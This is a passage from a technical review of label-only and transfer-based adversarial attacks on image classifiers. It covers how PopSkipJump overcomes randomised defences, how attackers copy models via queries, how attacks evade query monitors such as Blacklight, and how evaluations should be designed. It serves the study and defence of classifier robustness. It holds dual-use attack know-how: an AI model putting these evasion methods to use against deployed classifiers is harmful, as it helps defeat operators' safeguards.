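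To find the boundary, the attack models how the label probability changes along the search line. Let x run from 0 at the wrongly labelled image to 1 at the original. The assumed chance of getting the original label is

p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + e^(−4s(x − z)))

Here z is the position of the boundary, where the chance is one half, and s is the steepness of the curve. The noise floor, ε, is the chance of a misleading label even far from the boundary. A classifier without noise has an ε of 0 and an infinite s, so the curve becomes a step. For the two-pixel classifier with input noise of 0.02, the line from (0.6, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) has a z of about 0.69, an s of about 13 and an ε of 0.

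The search then works as follows:

1. List possible combinations of z, s and ε, and treat them all as equally likely. For CIFAR-10, the list covers 301 positions, 31 degrees of steepness and 2 noise floors.
2. For each point on the line, calculate how much its label should reveal about the three values. Query the most informative point.
3. Use Bayes' rule to make combinations that fit the returned label more likely and the others less likely.
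4. Repeat until further searching would save no more probes than it uses queries.

A misleading label shifts the probabilities only a little, and later labels can correct it, which an ordinary binary search does not allow.

For the number of probes, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues approximate the cosine between the estimated and true directions as

1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/(nα²))

where d is the number of input values and n the number of probes. The quantity α measures how closely the labels follow the probes' movement across the boundary. It is about 0.80 for reliable labels at a flat boundary. In each round, the attack calculates the cosine that HopSkipJump would reach without noise, then solves for the n that gives the same cosine with noise. This multiplies the usual number of probes by (0.80/α)². If noise halves α, the attack needs four times as many. If noise reverses 10% of the labels at random,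 it needs 1.56 times as many.

PopSkipJump also uses wider probes. On CIFAR-10, their radius is 0.185 times the current distance from the original, more than 500 times HopSkipJump's. At a distance of 1 and with noise of 0.02, the earlier formula for probe overhead gives a factor of 37 for this radius, compared with about 12 million for HopSkipJump's. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues chose the radius by widening the probes on networks without noise until the results began to get worse.

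The exact number of probes per round seems to matter less. Multiplying HopSkipJump's usual number by up to five on a noiseless network barely changed its distance for a given total number of queries. The researchers concede that their formulas may not be essential to the attack's success. The wide probes and the noise-tolerant search probably account for most of that success.

### Tests by type and strength of noise

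The simplest test replaced a fixed share of the labels on MNIST with other labels chosen at random. For each attack, the table gives the median distance divided by the median distance without noise, and the median number of queries.

| Attack | Distance, 5% replaced | Distance, 10% replaced | Queries, no noise | Queries, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopSkipJump | 1.05 | 1.08 | 14,270 | 17,931 |
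| HopSkipJump | 3.5 | 6.0 | 12,844 | 13,108 |
| HopSkipJump, three copies of each query | 1.3 | 2.2 | 38,532 | 40,813 |
| Boundary Attack | 34 | 34 | 27,560 | 27,551 |

Making one label in 20 random is enough to ruin the Boundary Attack and badly damage HopSkipJump. PopSkipJump still ends almost as close to the original input as it does without random labels, but uses about a quarter more queries.

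The main tests used 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and four kinds of randomness:

- Gaussian noise added to the input
- random cropping and resizing
- dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network
- a random draw of the label according to the class probabilities

After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump's median distance was nearly the same for every type and strength of noise, and it matched HopSkipJump's distance on the base network without noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the randomised defences add almost no robustness to the underlying models.

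The number of queries did depend on the noise. With weak noise it was close to HopSkipJump's, but at the highest strengths an attack could take a million queries, nearly 80 times as many as HopSkipJump used on the noiseless MNIST network. Direction probes outnumbered search queries by at least 100 to 1.

PopSkipJump's distances were also similar to those of two white-box attacks, including PGD. This comparison covered only the random draw of labels, on 100 MNIST images and 50 CIFAR-10 images. It favoured the white-box attacks because they had the true gradients and were not subject to the noise.

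### Majority voting over repeated queries

Taking a majority vote over repeated copies of a query also removes noise, but the attacker needs many copies when the labels are only a little better than chance. For the majority to be right at least 95% of the time, the attacker needs three copies if each label is right with probability 0.9, 67 if the probability is 0.6, and about 6,800 if it is 0.51.

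A binary search makes this worse because many of its tests fall near the boundary, where results are doubtful. Even if the attacker repeats queries until each of 12 such tests is 95% reliable, the chance that all 12 are right is only 54%. Repeating every query equally often also wastes queries on points far from the boundary, where one would be enough. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that HopSkipJump with majority voting needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump to reach the same distance. Giving it PopSkipJump's wider probes closed much of the gap, but it still needed more queries.

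Voting over copies of the same image works only if the defence draws fresh, independent noise for each copy. An operator could instead compute the noise from the image and a secret key, so that identical queries always get identical labels and repeating a query reveals nothing new. But the attacker could get new noise by changing one pixel in each copy by the smallest possible step, which would barely alter the image. PopSkipJump's direction probes already differ from one another, so keyed noise would mainly affect its boundary search.

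*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) tested a different kind of probing attack, in which the attacker submitted each exploratory input repeatedly and discarded those that got inconsistent replies. After this filtering, the results differed by only 5.1% on average from those on a separate group of robust models. The paper concludes that randomisation gives no effective security against attackers who probe.

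Voting recovers the label that the noisy classifier returns most often, which may differ from the base network's label. If noise has moved the boundary outwards, the attacker finds this more distant boundary, and the noise has added real robustness as well as increasing the number of queries needed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' results are evidence against this, because they measured distance to the noisy classifier's own boundary and found it almost constant. However, they tested only images that were classified correctly at least 75% of the time under a particular strength of random cropping.

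### HopSkipJump against three defences

The 2019 tests of HopSkipJump also support the sceptics. Chen and colleagues attacked three MNIST networks, each with a different defence: defensive distillation, adversarial training, and region-based classification, which takes a majority vote over random points around the image.

Region-based classification made the binary search unstable because labels near the boundary were uncertain, so Chen and colleagues stopped the search earlier, once it had narrowed the interval to 1% of its original length. With 2,000 queries, HopSkipJump then succeeded on 82% of images within an l-infinity limit of 0.3 and on 93% within an l2 limit of 3.0. Against the distilled network, it succeeded on 91% with the same number of queries and l2 limit. But the adversarially trained network still had an accuracy of 87.58% within the same l-infinity limit after 50,000 queries.

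Changing the model's weights made far more difference than adding noise or distorting its confidence. Chen and colleagues chose MNIST because adversarial training works especially well on it, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other images.

*RobustBlack* argues that researchers have mostly benchmarked black-box attacks against weak defences and have neglected stronger base models. Its results on a robust ImageNet network support this argument, although the attacks were not label-only.

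### The defenders' reply about queries

Defenders reply that extra queries cost an attacker money and take time. At Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests per minute, PopSkipJump's 14,270 queries on a noiseless network would take about eight minutes, while a million would take more than nine hours. If the service charged a dollar per thousand queries, the price of one adversarial image would rise from $14 to $1,000. Chen and colleagues add that a service may treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud and block them.

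Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concede that the feasibility of such attacks will depend greatly on the noise level, since noise can raise the number of queries by orders of magnitude. The effect was milder in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), which found that randomising the input forced even white-box attackers to use more iterations or larger perturbations. The paper calls this gain positive but limited.

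The reply is convincing when the operator can enforce a query limit, but not when attackers can run the model on their own hardware and query it without limit. Noise multiplies the number of queries that the best attack needs, so its protection may also shrink as newer attacks need fewer. The protection from a distant decision boundary doesn't depend on the attacker's query budget in this way.

### Why a later test found a gain from noise

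Zimmer and colleagues also used PopSkipJump, but they found that constant noise of 0.05 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47% to 71%. Their experiment measured something different from the one that found noise adds almost nothing, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | Zimmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 base model | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121, calibrated |
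| Queries per image | As many as 32 rounds require, up to about a million | At most 20,000 |
| Distance limit | None | l2 distance of 3 |
| Measure | Median distance to the boundary along the direction found | Share of images without a mislabelled result inside the limit |
| CIFAR-10 images | 500, reliably labelled under random cropping | 100, correctly labelled without a defence |

The base models are unlikely to explain the disagreement, since they share an architecture and calibration changes no labels. The query budgets differ much more. PopSkipJump's probe radius shrinks as the attack approaches the original, so overcoming the same noise takes more probes. With noise of 0.05, the flat-boundary formula multiplies the number of probes by about 26 at a distance of 3 and by about 225 at a distance of 1. A first round at a distance of 1 would need more than 22,000 probes, which exceeds the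 whole budget of 20,000. Without noise, that budget is enough for about 40 rounds. These figures assume that Zimmer and colleagues kept the published probe radius, but a smaller one would make the shortage worse.

A shortage of queries would raise measured robust accuracy without moving the model's decision boundary. The earlier tests by Byun and colleagues fit this explanation, because repeating each query clearly helped HopSkipJump only at the largest query budget they tested.

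The measures also differ in a way that may explain why PopSkipJump failed on 47% of images when there was no defence. PopSkipJump places its result at the estimated centre of the boundary without checking which side it is on, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that the result may still have the correct label. For their evaluation, they therefore used the classifier's true probabilities to move each result to the exact boundary. Distance is very unlikely to explain the failures, since HopSkipJump gets far inside the distance limit with the same number of queries.

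Zimmer and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the final image has a wrong label. If the final images fell evenly on both sides of the decision boundary, about half of the attacks would fail, which is close to the failure rate they measured on the undefended network. An attacker could avoid most of these failures by moving each final image slightly further from the original.

This can't be the whole explanation, because robust accuracy without a defence was much lower on CIFAR-100 and much higher on ImageNet. Other details of the runs must matter too. The explanation also doesn't account for the gain from noise on CIFAR-10, because results on the correct side of the boundary would lower success rates with and without noise. The query limit is the most likely cause of that gain, although neither experiment rules out a small shift in the boundary. The choice of base model still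 mattered more in the same tests, where an adversarially trained network kept 83% robust accuracy.

### What a deciding experiment would hold fixed

To separate robustness from the number of queries an attack needs, an experimenter would vary only the noise strength and the query budget, keeping the network weights, images, distance limit and attack the same. The budget would have to range from about 1,000 queries to well over a million. For each noise strength, the attacker should tune the probe radius and finish by moving the image slightly past the boundary. The experimenter would then judge each finished image by its most common label over many fresh draws of noise, so that one lucky draw could not decide the result.

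If noise only increases the number of queries an attack needs, robust accuracy with noise should fall to the level without noise as the query budget grows. If a gap remains at the largest budgets, the noise may have moved the decision boundary. A white-box attack on the majority-vote classifier could test this by measuring the distance to its boundary directly. Repeating the experiment on an adversarially trained network would show whether noise strength or the base model matters more.

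The experiment would need about 400 images per setting, rather than 100, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference near 50% robust accuracy if the samples are independent. The computation is manageable, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues needed only a few minutes per CIFAR-10 image on one consumer graphics card, even at high noise.

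## Whether a defender can choose settings by type of attack

An operator has to configure a defence before any attack arrives, and every attacker then faces the same settings. Supporters of attack-specific settings assume that the operator can tell in advance which type of attack to expect. Critics reply that attackers choose their attack after the settings are fixed and will pick whichever type the settings handle worst. The two sides disagree largely about how much an operator can know about attackers.

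### Committing before the attack

An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose a defence has three noise strengths, and experimenters measure robust accuracy under two attacks.

| Noise | Transfer-based attack | Label-only attack | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Medium | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Strong | 45 | 75 | 45 |

Experimenters who tune the defence separately for each attack would report 70% and 75% accuracy. No single setting keeps at least 70% against both attacks, though a reader could easily conclude from these figures that one does. If the attacker can choose the attack, the operator's best option is medium noise, which gives 60%. In general, a single setting's worst-case accuracy can equal the lowest of the separately tuned figures but never exceed it.

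Choosing the setting at random doesn't solve the problem. If the operator tosses a coin to choose weak or strong noise when he installs the defence, expected accuracy is 57.5% under either attack, still below 60%. An attacker who can query the service might also work out which setting it uses.

A defender loses nothing by committing to one setting if that setting is best against every attack. This was nearly the case in Byun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, where a noise strength of 0.01 was the best of those tried, or within half a point of the best, against all four label-only attacks.

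### When the deployment rules out attacks

Attack-specific settings are reasonable when the deployment makes some attacks impossible. In the example, an operator who was certain that all attacks would be label-only should choose strong noise and could expect 75%.

Suya and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can query the target before submitting the final image, how much each answer reveals, and the quality and quantity of the data they start with. Attackers can also use ready-made models that they download. The table applies these distinctions to some common deployments.

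| Deployment | Attacks ruled out | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Secret model, service returns scores | Gradient-based | Score-based, label-only, transfer-based |
| Secret model, service returns only labels | Gradient-based, score-based | Label-only, transfer-based |
| Secret model that the attacker cannot query beforehand | Gradient-based, score-based, label-only | Transfer-based |
| Encrypted model on the attacker's hardware, returning only labels | Gradient-based and score-based, while the encryption holds | Label-only without a query limit, transfer-based |
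| Published or leaked model | None | All |

Settings tuned to label-only attacks make the most sense for a service that returns only labels, but even there the operator has to consider transfer-based attacks, which can work without queries to the service. Suya and colleagues give the example of an attacker who must get malware past a victim's filter and has no way to test it against that filter first.

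### How copies and leaks weaken the assumption

A transfer-based attacker needs neither scores nor the model's weights. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, studied an attacker who builds a substitute with the service's help:

1. He obtains between 1% and 100% of the images on which the operator trained the classifier.
2. He sends these images to the defended service and records the labels.
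3. He trains his own network on the images and the recorded labels.
4. He runs a gradient-based attack on this network and submits the finished images to the service.

Settings meant to disrupt a label-only search should barely hinder the copying in the second step, because most of the images used for copying are far from the decision boundary. Small input noise therefore rarely changes their labels, and a conditional defence usually stays off. A monitor that looks for near-identical queries will find few, because the photographs differ from one another.

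The success of transfer-based attacks depends heavily on the base model. *RobustBlack* tested these attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with an l-infinity limit of 4/255. LGV, which attacks many slightly different versions of a substitute model, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on about 90% of images and an adversarially trained one on about 3%. An operator who puts label-only settings on an ordinary network may therefore leave it badly exposed to transfer-based attacks, although the experiment didn't test whether input noise or a threshold would have stopped some of the images.

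Attackers can also use robust models as substitutes. Against a robust Swin-L, one of the strongest models in the test, robust substitutes raised the success rate of the transfer-based attack GHOST from 0.5% to 8.2%, and that of BASES, which combines substitutes with queries, from 1.3% to 12.6%. Against an ordinary network, they lowered success by an average of 35 percentage points, so the attacker does best with a substitute that resembles the target. Published robust models therefore make attacks on other robust models more likely to succeed, though most still fail.

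If the model leaks, the attacker can compute exact gradients, and the operator may not know about the leak. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results allow a rough estimate of how confident an operator would need to be in the model's secrecy to choose their purifier, ADBM, over an adversarially trained network. ADBM kept 91.3% accuracy under the label-only attack RayS and 47.7% under a white-box attack, while the adversarially trained network kept 81.9% and 70.7%.

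If a share q of attackers has the model, choosing the purifier gains 9.4 points against the other attackers and loses 23 points against those with the model. The purifier is better on average only if 9.4 × (1 − q) is greater than 23 × q, so q must be below 0.29. The true limit is probably lower, because Li and colleagues did not adapt RayS to the purifier's randomness. An operator who cares about the worst case should choose the adversarially trained network if the model could leak.

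### A comparison at equal clean accuracy

Zimmer and colleagues compared their conditional defence with several methods that change how the network is trained. They grouped the CIFAR-10 results by clean accuracy, so that a defence could not look better by giving up accuracy on ordinary images. At about 91% clean accuracy, the conditional defence appears to do better than an adversarially trained model against SurFree, scoring 84% to the model's 76%, but worse against PopSkipJump, scoring 43% to the model's 83%.

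However, the conditional defence's two scores come from different versions of the defence. Zimmer and colleagues used random cropping against PopSkipJump, where it scored 43%, and JPEG compression against SurFree, where it scored 84%. The thresholds also seem to differ, since in their full results the 43% matches a tau of 0.9 with the smallest crop and the 84% matches a tau of 0.97 with fairly mild compression.

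Swapping these thresholds makes both systems worse. With a tau of 0.97, the same cropping lowers clean accuracy to 66% and robust accuracy to 37%. With a tau of 0.9, the same compression keeps only 61% accuracy under SurFree. An operator could apply cropping and compression together, but the combination would have its own clean accuracy, and there are no results for it against either attack.

The table shows the worst case that the experiments support for each system. It includes once-for-all adversarial training (OAT), which lets the operator adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy after training.

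| System | Clean accuracy | PopSkipJump | SurFree | Worst case over both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95 | 41 to 47 | 21 | At most 21 |
| Conditional cropping | 91 | 43 | Not tested | At most 43 |
| Conditional JPEG | 91 | Not tested | 84 | At most 84 |
| Adversarial training | 91 | 83 | 76 | At most 76 |
| OAT, set for accuracy | 91 | 67 | 47 | At most 47 |
| OAT, set for robustness | 88 | 77 | 82 | At most 77 |

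These are upper limits because an attacker may try both attacks on the same image. PopSkipJump fooled the adversarially trained model on 17% of images and SurFree on 24%. If both tests used the same 100 images, the model's accuracy against an attacker who tries both is between 59% (if the two attacks never succeeded on the same image) and 76% (if SurFree succeeded on every image that PopSkipJump did).

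The experiments give no useful lower limit for conditional JPEG. Compression isn't random, so PopSkipJump gets reliable labels, and no result shows that compression would stop it. The upper limit for conditional cropping is 43%, only two images better than the undefended network's 41% in the same series of runs, and conditional cropping's clean accuracy is four points lower.

Zimmer and colleagues had a good reason to leave SurFree out of the cropping tests. SurFree assumes reliable labels, so its failure against a random defence would have shown little. That reason doesn't apply to the missing test of PopSkipJump against JPEG, because PopSkipJump also works when labels are reliable. Its absence matters most for the claim that conditional defence can compete with adversarial training.

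On 100 images, conditional JPEG beat adversarial training by 8 points under SurFree, but the 95% interval is about 11 points either way, so that lead could be chance. Under PopSkipJump, adversarial training beat conditional cropping by 40 points, which is too much to be chance given an interval of about 12 points either way.

The OAT results do not support choosing settings by type of attack. Moving from 91% to 88% clean accuracy improved robust accuracy against both attacks, so an operator would make the same adjustment whichever attack they expected. The choice of setting depends on how much clean accuracy the operator is willing to lose.

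### How the choice of attacks affects the verdict

An evaluation that leaves out a type of attack can miss a defence's weakest point. Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences using substitute models and omitted query-based attacks, citing earlier claims that even slight randomness can defeat such attacks. Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy on adversarial images by less than 25 percentage points compared with no defence.

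The omission is hard to justify for most of these defences. Mahmood and colleagues classify only four of the nine as transforming the input at random, so the other five don't give a label-only attacker that kind of noise to overcome. Randomness doesn't guarantee protection either. PopSkipJump appeared the following year, and in Zimmer and colleagues' comparison, a network with internal noise layers kept only 20% accuracy under PopSkipJump and 19% under SurFree.

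*RobustBlack* provides evidence that a good defence against white-box attacks is usually a good defence against black-box ones too. It reports tests of nine robust ImageNet models against AutoAttack, the standard white-box suite, and 14 black-box attacks. For three of these attacks, the table gives the percentage of images on which each succeeded.

| Robust model | AutoAttack | Square (scores) | SignFlip (labels only) |
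|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5 | 20.6 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| WideResNet-50 | 42.9 | 15.1 | 3.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| Swin-L | 26.0 | 8.7 | 1.7 |

Both black-box attacks become less successful as the models become more resistant to AutoAttack, although the differences among the strongest models are small. An operator who chose a model by its white-box results would also choose well against these two attacks. The evidence on label-only attacks is limited, however, because SignFlip was the only one tested and it succeeded on no more than 40% of images even against an undefended network.

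One of the nine models was a nonlinear mixture of a robust network and an ordinary one. It ranked second against AutoAttack, but seven attacks that use substitutes did better against it than against simpler adversarially trained models. *RobustBlack* suggests that the mixture's ordinary network shares weaknesses with the ordinary substitutes. A mixture can therefore do well against one type of attack and badly against another, which supports part of the case for reweighting. But a service that returns only labels is still open to transfer-based attacks, so its operator cannot ignore this weakness. Giving the robust network more influence might help, though the experiments don't test this.

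Zheng and colleagues instead tested defences against targeted attacks on ImageNet, with an l-infinity limit of 0.03 and up to 100,000 queries. Input noise mainly increased the number of queries, while success rates stayed similar or fell slightly, which agrees with the sceptics' claim that noise mostly delays attacks. Adversarial training greatly lowered the success rates of many attacks, while the average number of queries stayed similar.

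However, the average number of queries can mislead because it covers only successful attacks. Suppose three images take 1,000, 2,000 and 9,000 queries to attack, for an average of 4,000. A defence that doubles all three numbers would raise the third to 18,000, and with a budget of 10,000 the attack on that image would fail. The average over the two remaining successes would be 3,000, so the defence would appear to have made attacks easier. Similar averages for adversarially trained and ordinary networks therefore don't show that each image takes the same number of queries to attack on both.

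Success rates in these tests varied widely between label-only attacks. OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image, several others succeeded on about 40%, and SignFlip and RayS succeeded on more than 70% under every defence. An operator who tuned settings against Sign-OPT could wrongly conclude that almost any setting was safe.

SignFlip's success rate of over 70% is far higher than the 4.3% that *RobustBlack* found on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Zheng and colleagues allowed perturbations almost twice as large, and one of their two adversarially trained networks had been trained against perturbations of at most 1/255. Their large query budget may also have helped. But their attacks were targeted, which should have made success harder, so these differences may not explain the whole gap. Neither result is a reliable estimate of how well adversarial training works against label-only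 attacks in general.

Experiments can also mislead when attackers have unequal resources. Suya and colleagues found that some papers compare a new attack with older ones that have less information. When they gave a weaker baseline in one paper access to substitute models, the paper's claim to have a better attack no longer held. Defence settings tuned against attackers without substitutes may likewise look better than they would in a deployment where substitutes are easy to download. Suya and colleagues also recommend comparing transfer-based attacks by running time instead of the number of optimisation steps, because some attacks can complete more steps in the same time and succeed more often.

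### Tuning the attack and the defence against each other

A defence could avoid fixed settings by changing its behaviour during an attack. *The Adaptive Arms Race* studies such active defences, which respond to suspicious queries by refusing to answer or giving misleading answers. An attacker can adapt too, for example by spacing queries differently or rotating images slightly so that they look less alike.

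The paper treats attacker and defender as players in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It tunes each side's parameters in response to the other using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a strategy by trial and error according to a reward. In the usual adaptive attack, researchers study a defence and choose the attack's parameters by hand, and a poor choice makes the defence look stronger than it is.

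The paper's main finding on defence is that active defences are needed alongside adversarial training but are not sufficient alone. A network's decision boundary stays fixed during an attack, so a patient attacker who sees only labels can keep searching even if the network was adversarially trained. An active defence can interrupt the search, but if that defence is fixed, attackers who tune their behaviour eventually get past it. The paper concludes that the defence also needs to adapt.

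The paper's tests of query monitoring illustrate this. An attack called OARS, which learns from rejected queries, had already defeated Blacklight, a monitor that looks for similar queries. In the new experiments, attacks evaded Blacklight even without knowing which queries it had rejected. The paper's own monitor withstood OARS and can link one attacker's queries without account names or network addresses. The paper also reports that its tuned strategies outperformed adversarial training alone, which supports using both kinds of defence together.

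These findings weaken the case for a fixed setting, but an operator who installs an adaptive defence still commits to a rule for changing settings, and an attacker can try to exploit that rule. A strategy learned from one group of attacks may also do poorly against new ones. The paper covers only attackers who interact with the service, so the base model still has to withstand transfer-based attackers who submit a single finished image.

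### Tests for a claim about attack-specific settings

A convincing case for choosing settings by type of attack would need four things:

1. **One fixed configuration.** Experimenters should choose the base model, noise strength, threshold and weights on separate images, then run every attack that the deployment allows against that exact system. An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all of them. They should also test the best compromise setting, because the benefit of knowing the attack is the improvement over that compromise.
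2. **Attacks suited to the defence's randomness.** A random defence needs a label-only attack that tolerates misleading labels, and white-box attacks that average gradients if the model could leak. A defence without randomness should face several ordinary label-only attacks, since their strength varies so much. Both should face transfer-based attacks from ordinary and robust substitutes.
3. **Several query budgets.** Results at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries would show whether a setting keeps its advantage or only delays the attacker. A success rate at each budget, counting failures, is safer than an average over successful attacks.
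4. **Clean accuracy beside robust accuracy.** Both figures should come from the same configuration, with clean accuracy measured on the whole test set. Otherwise a stronger setting may appear to improve the defence when an operator could have got the same robust accuracy with fewer errors on ordinary images.
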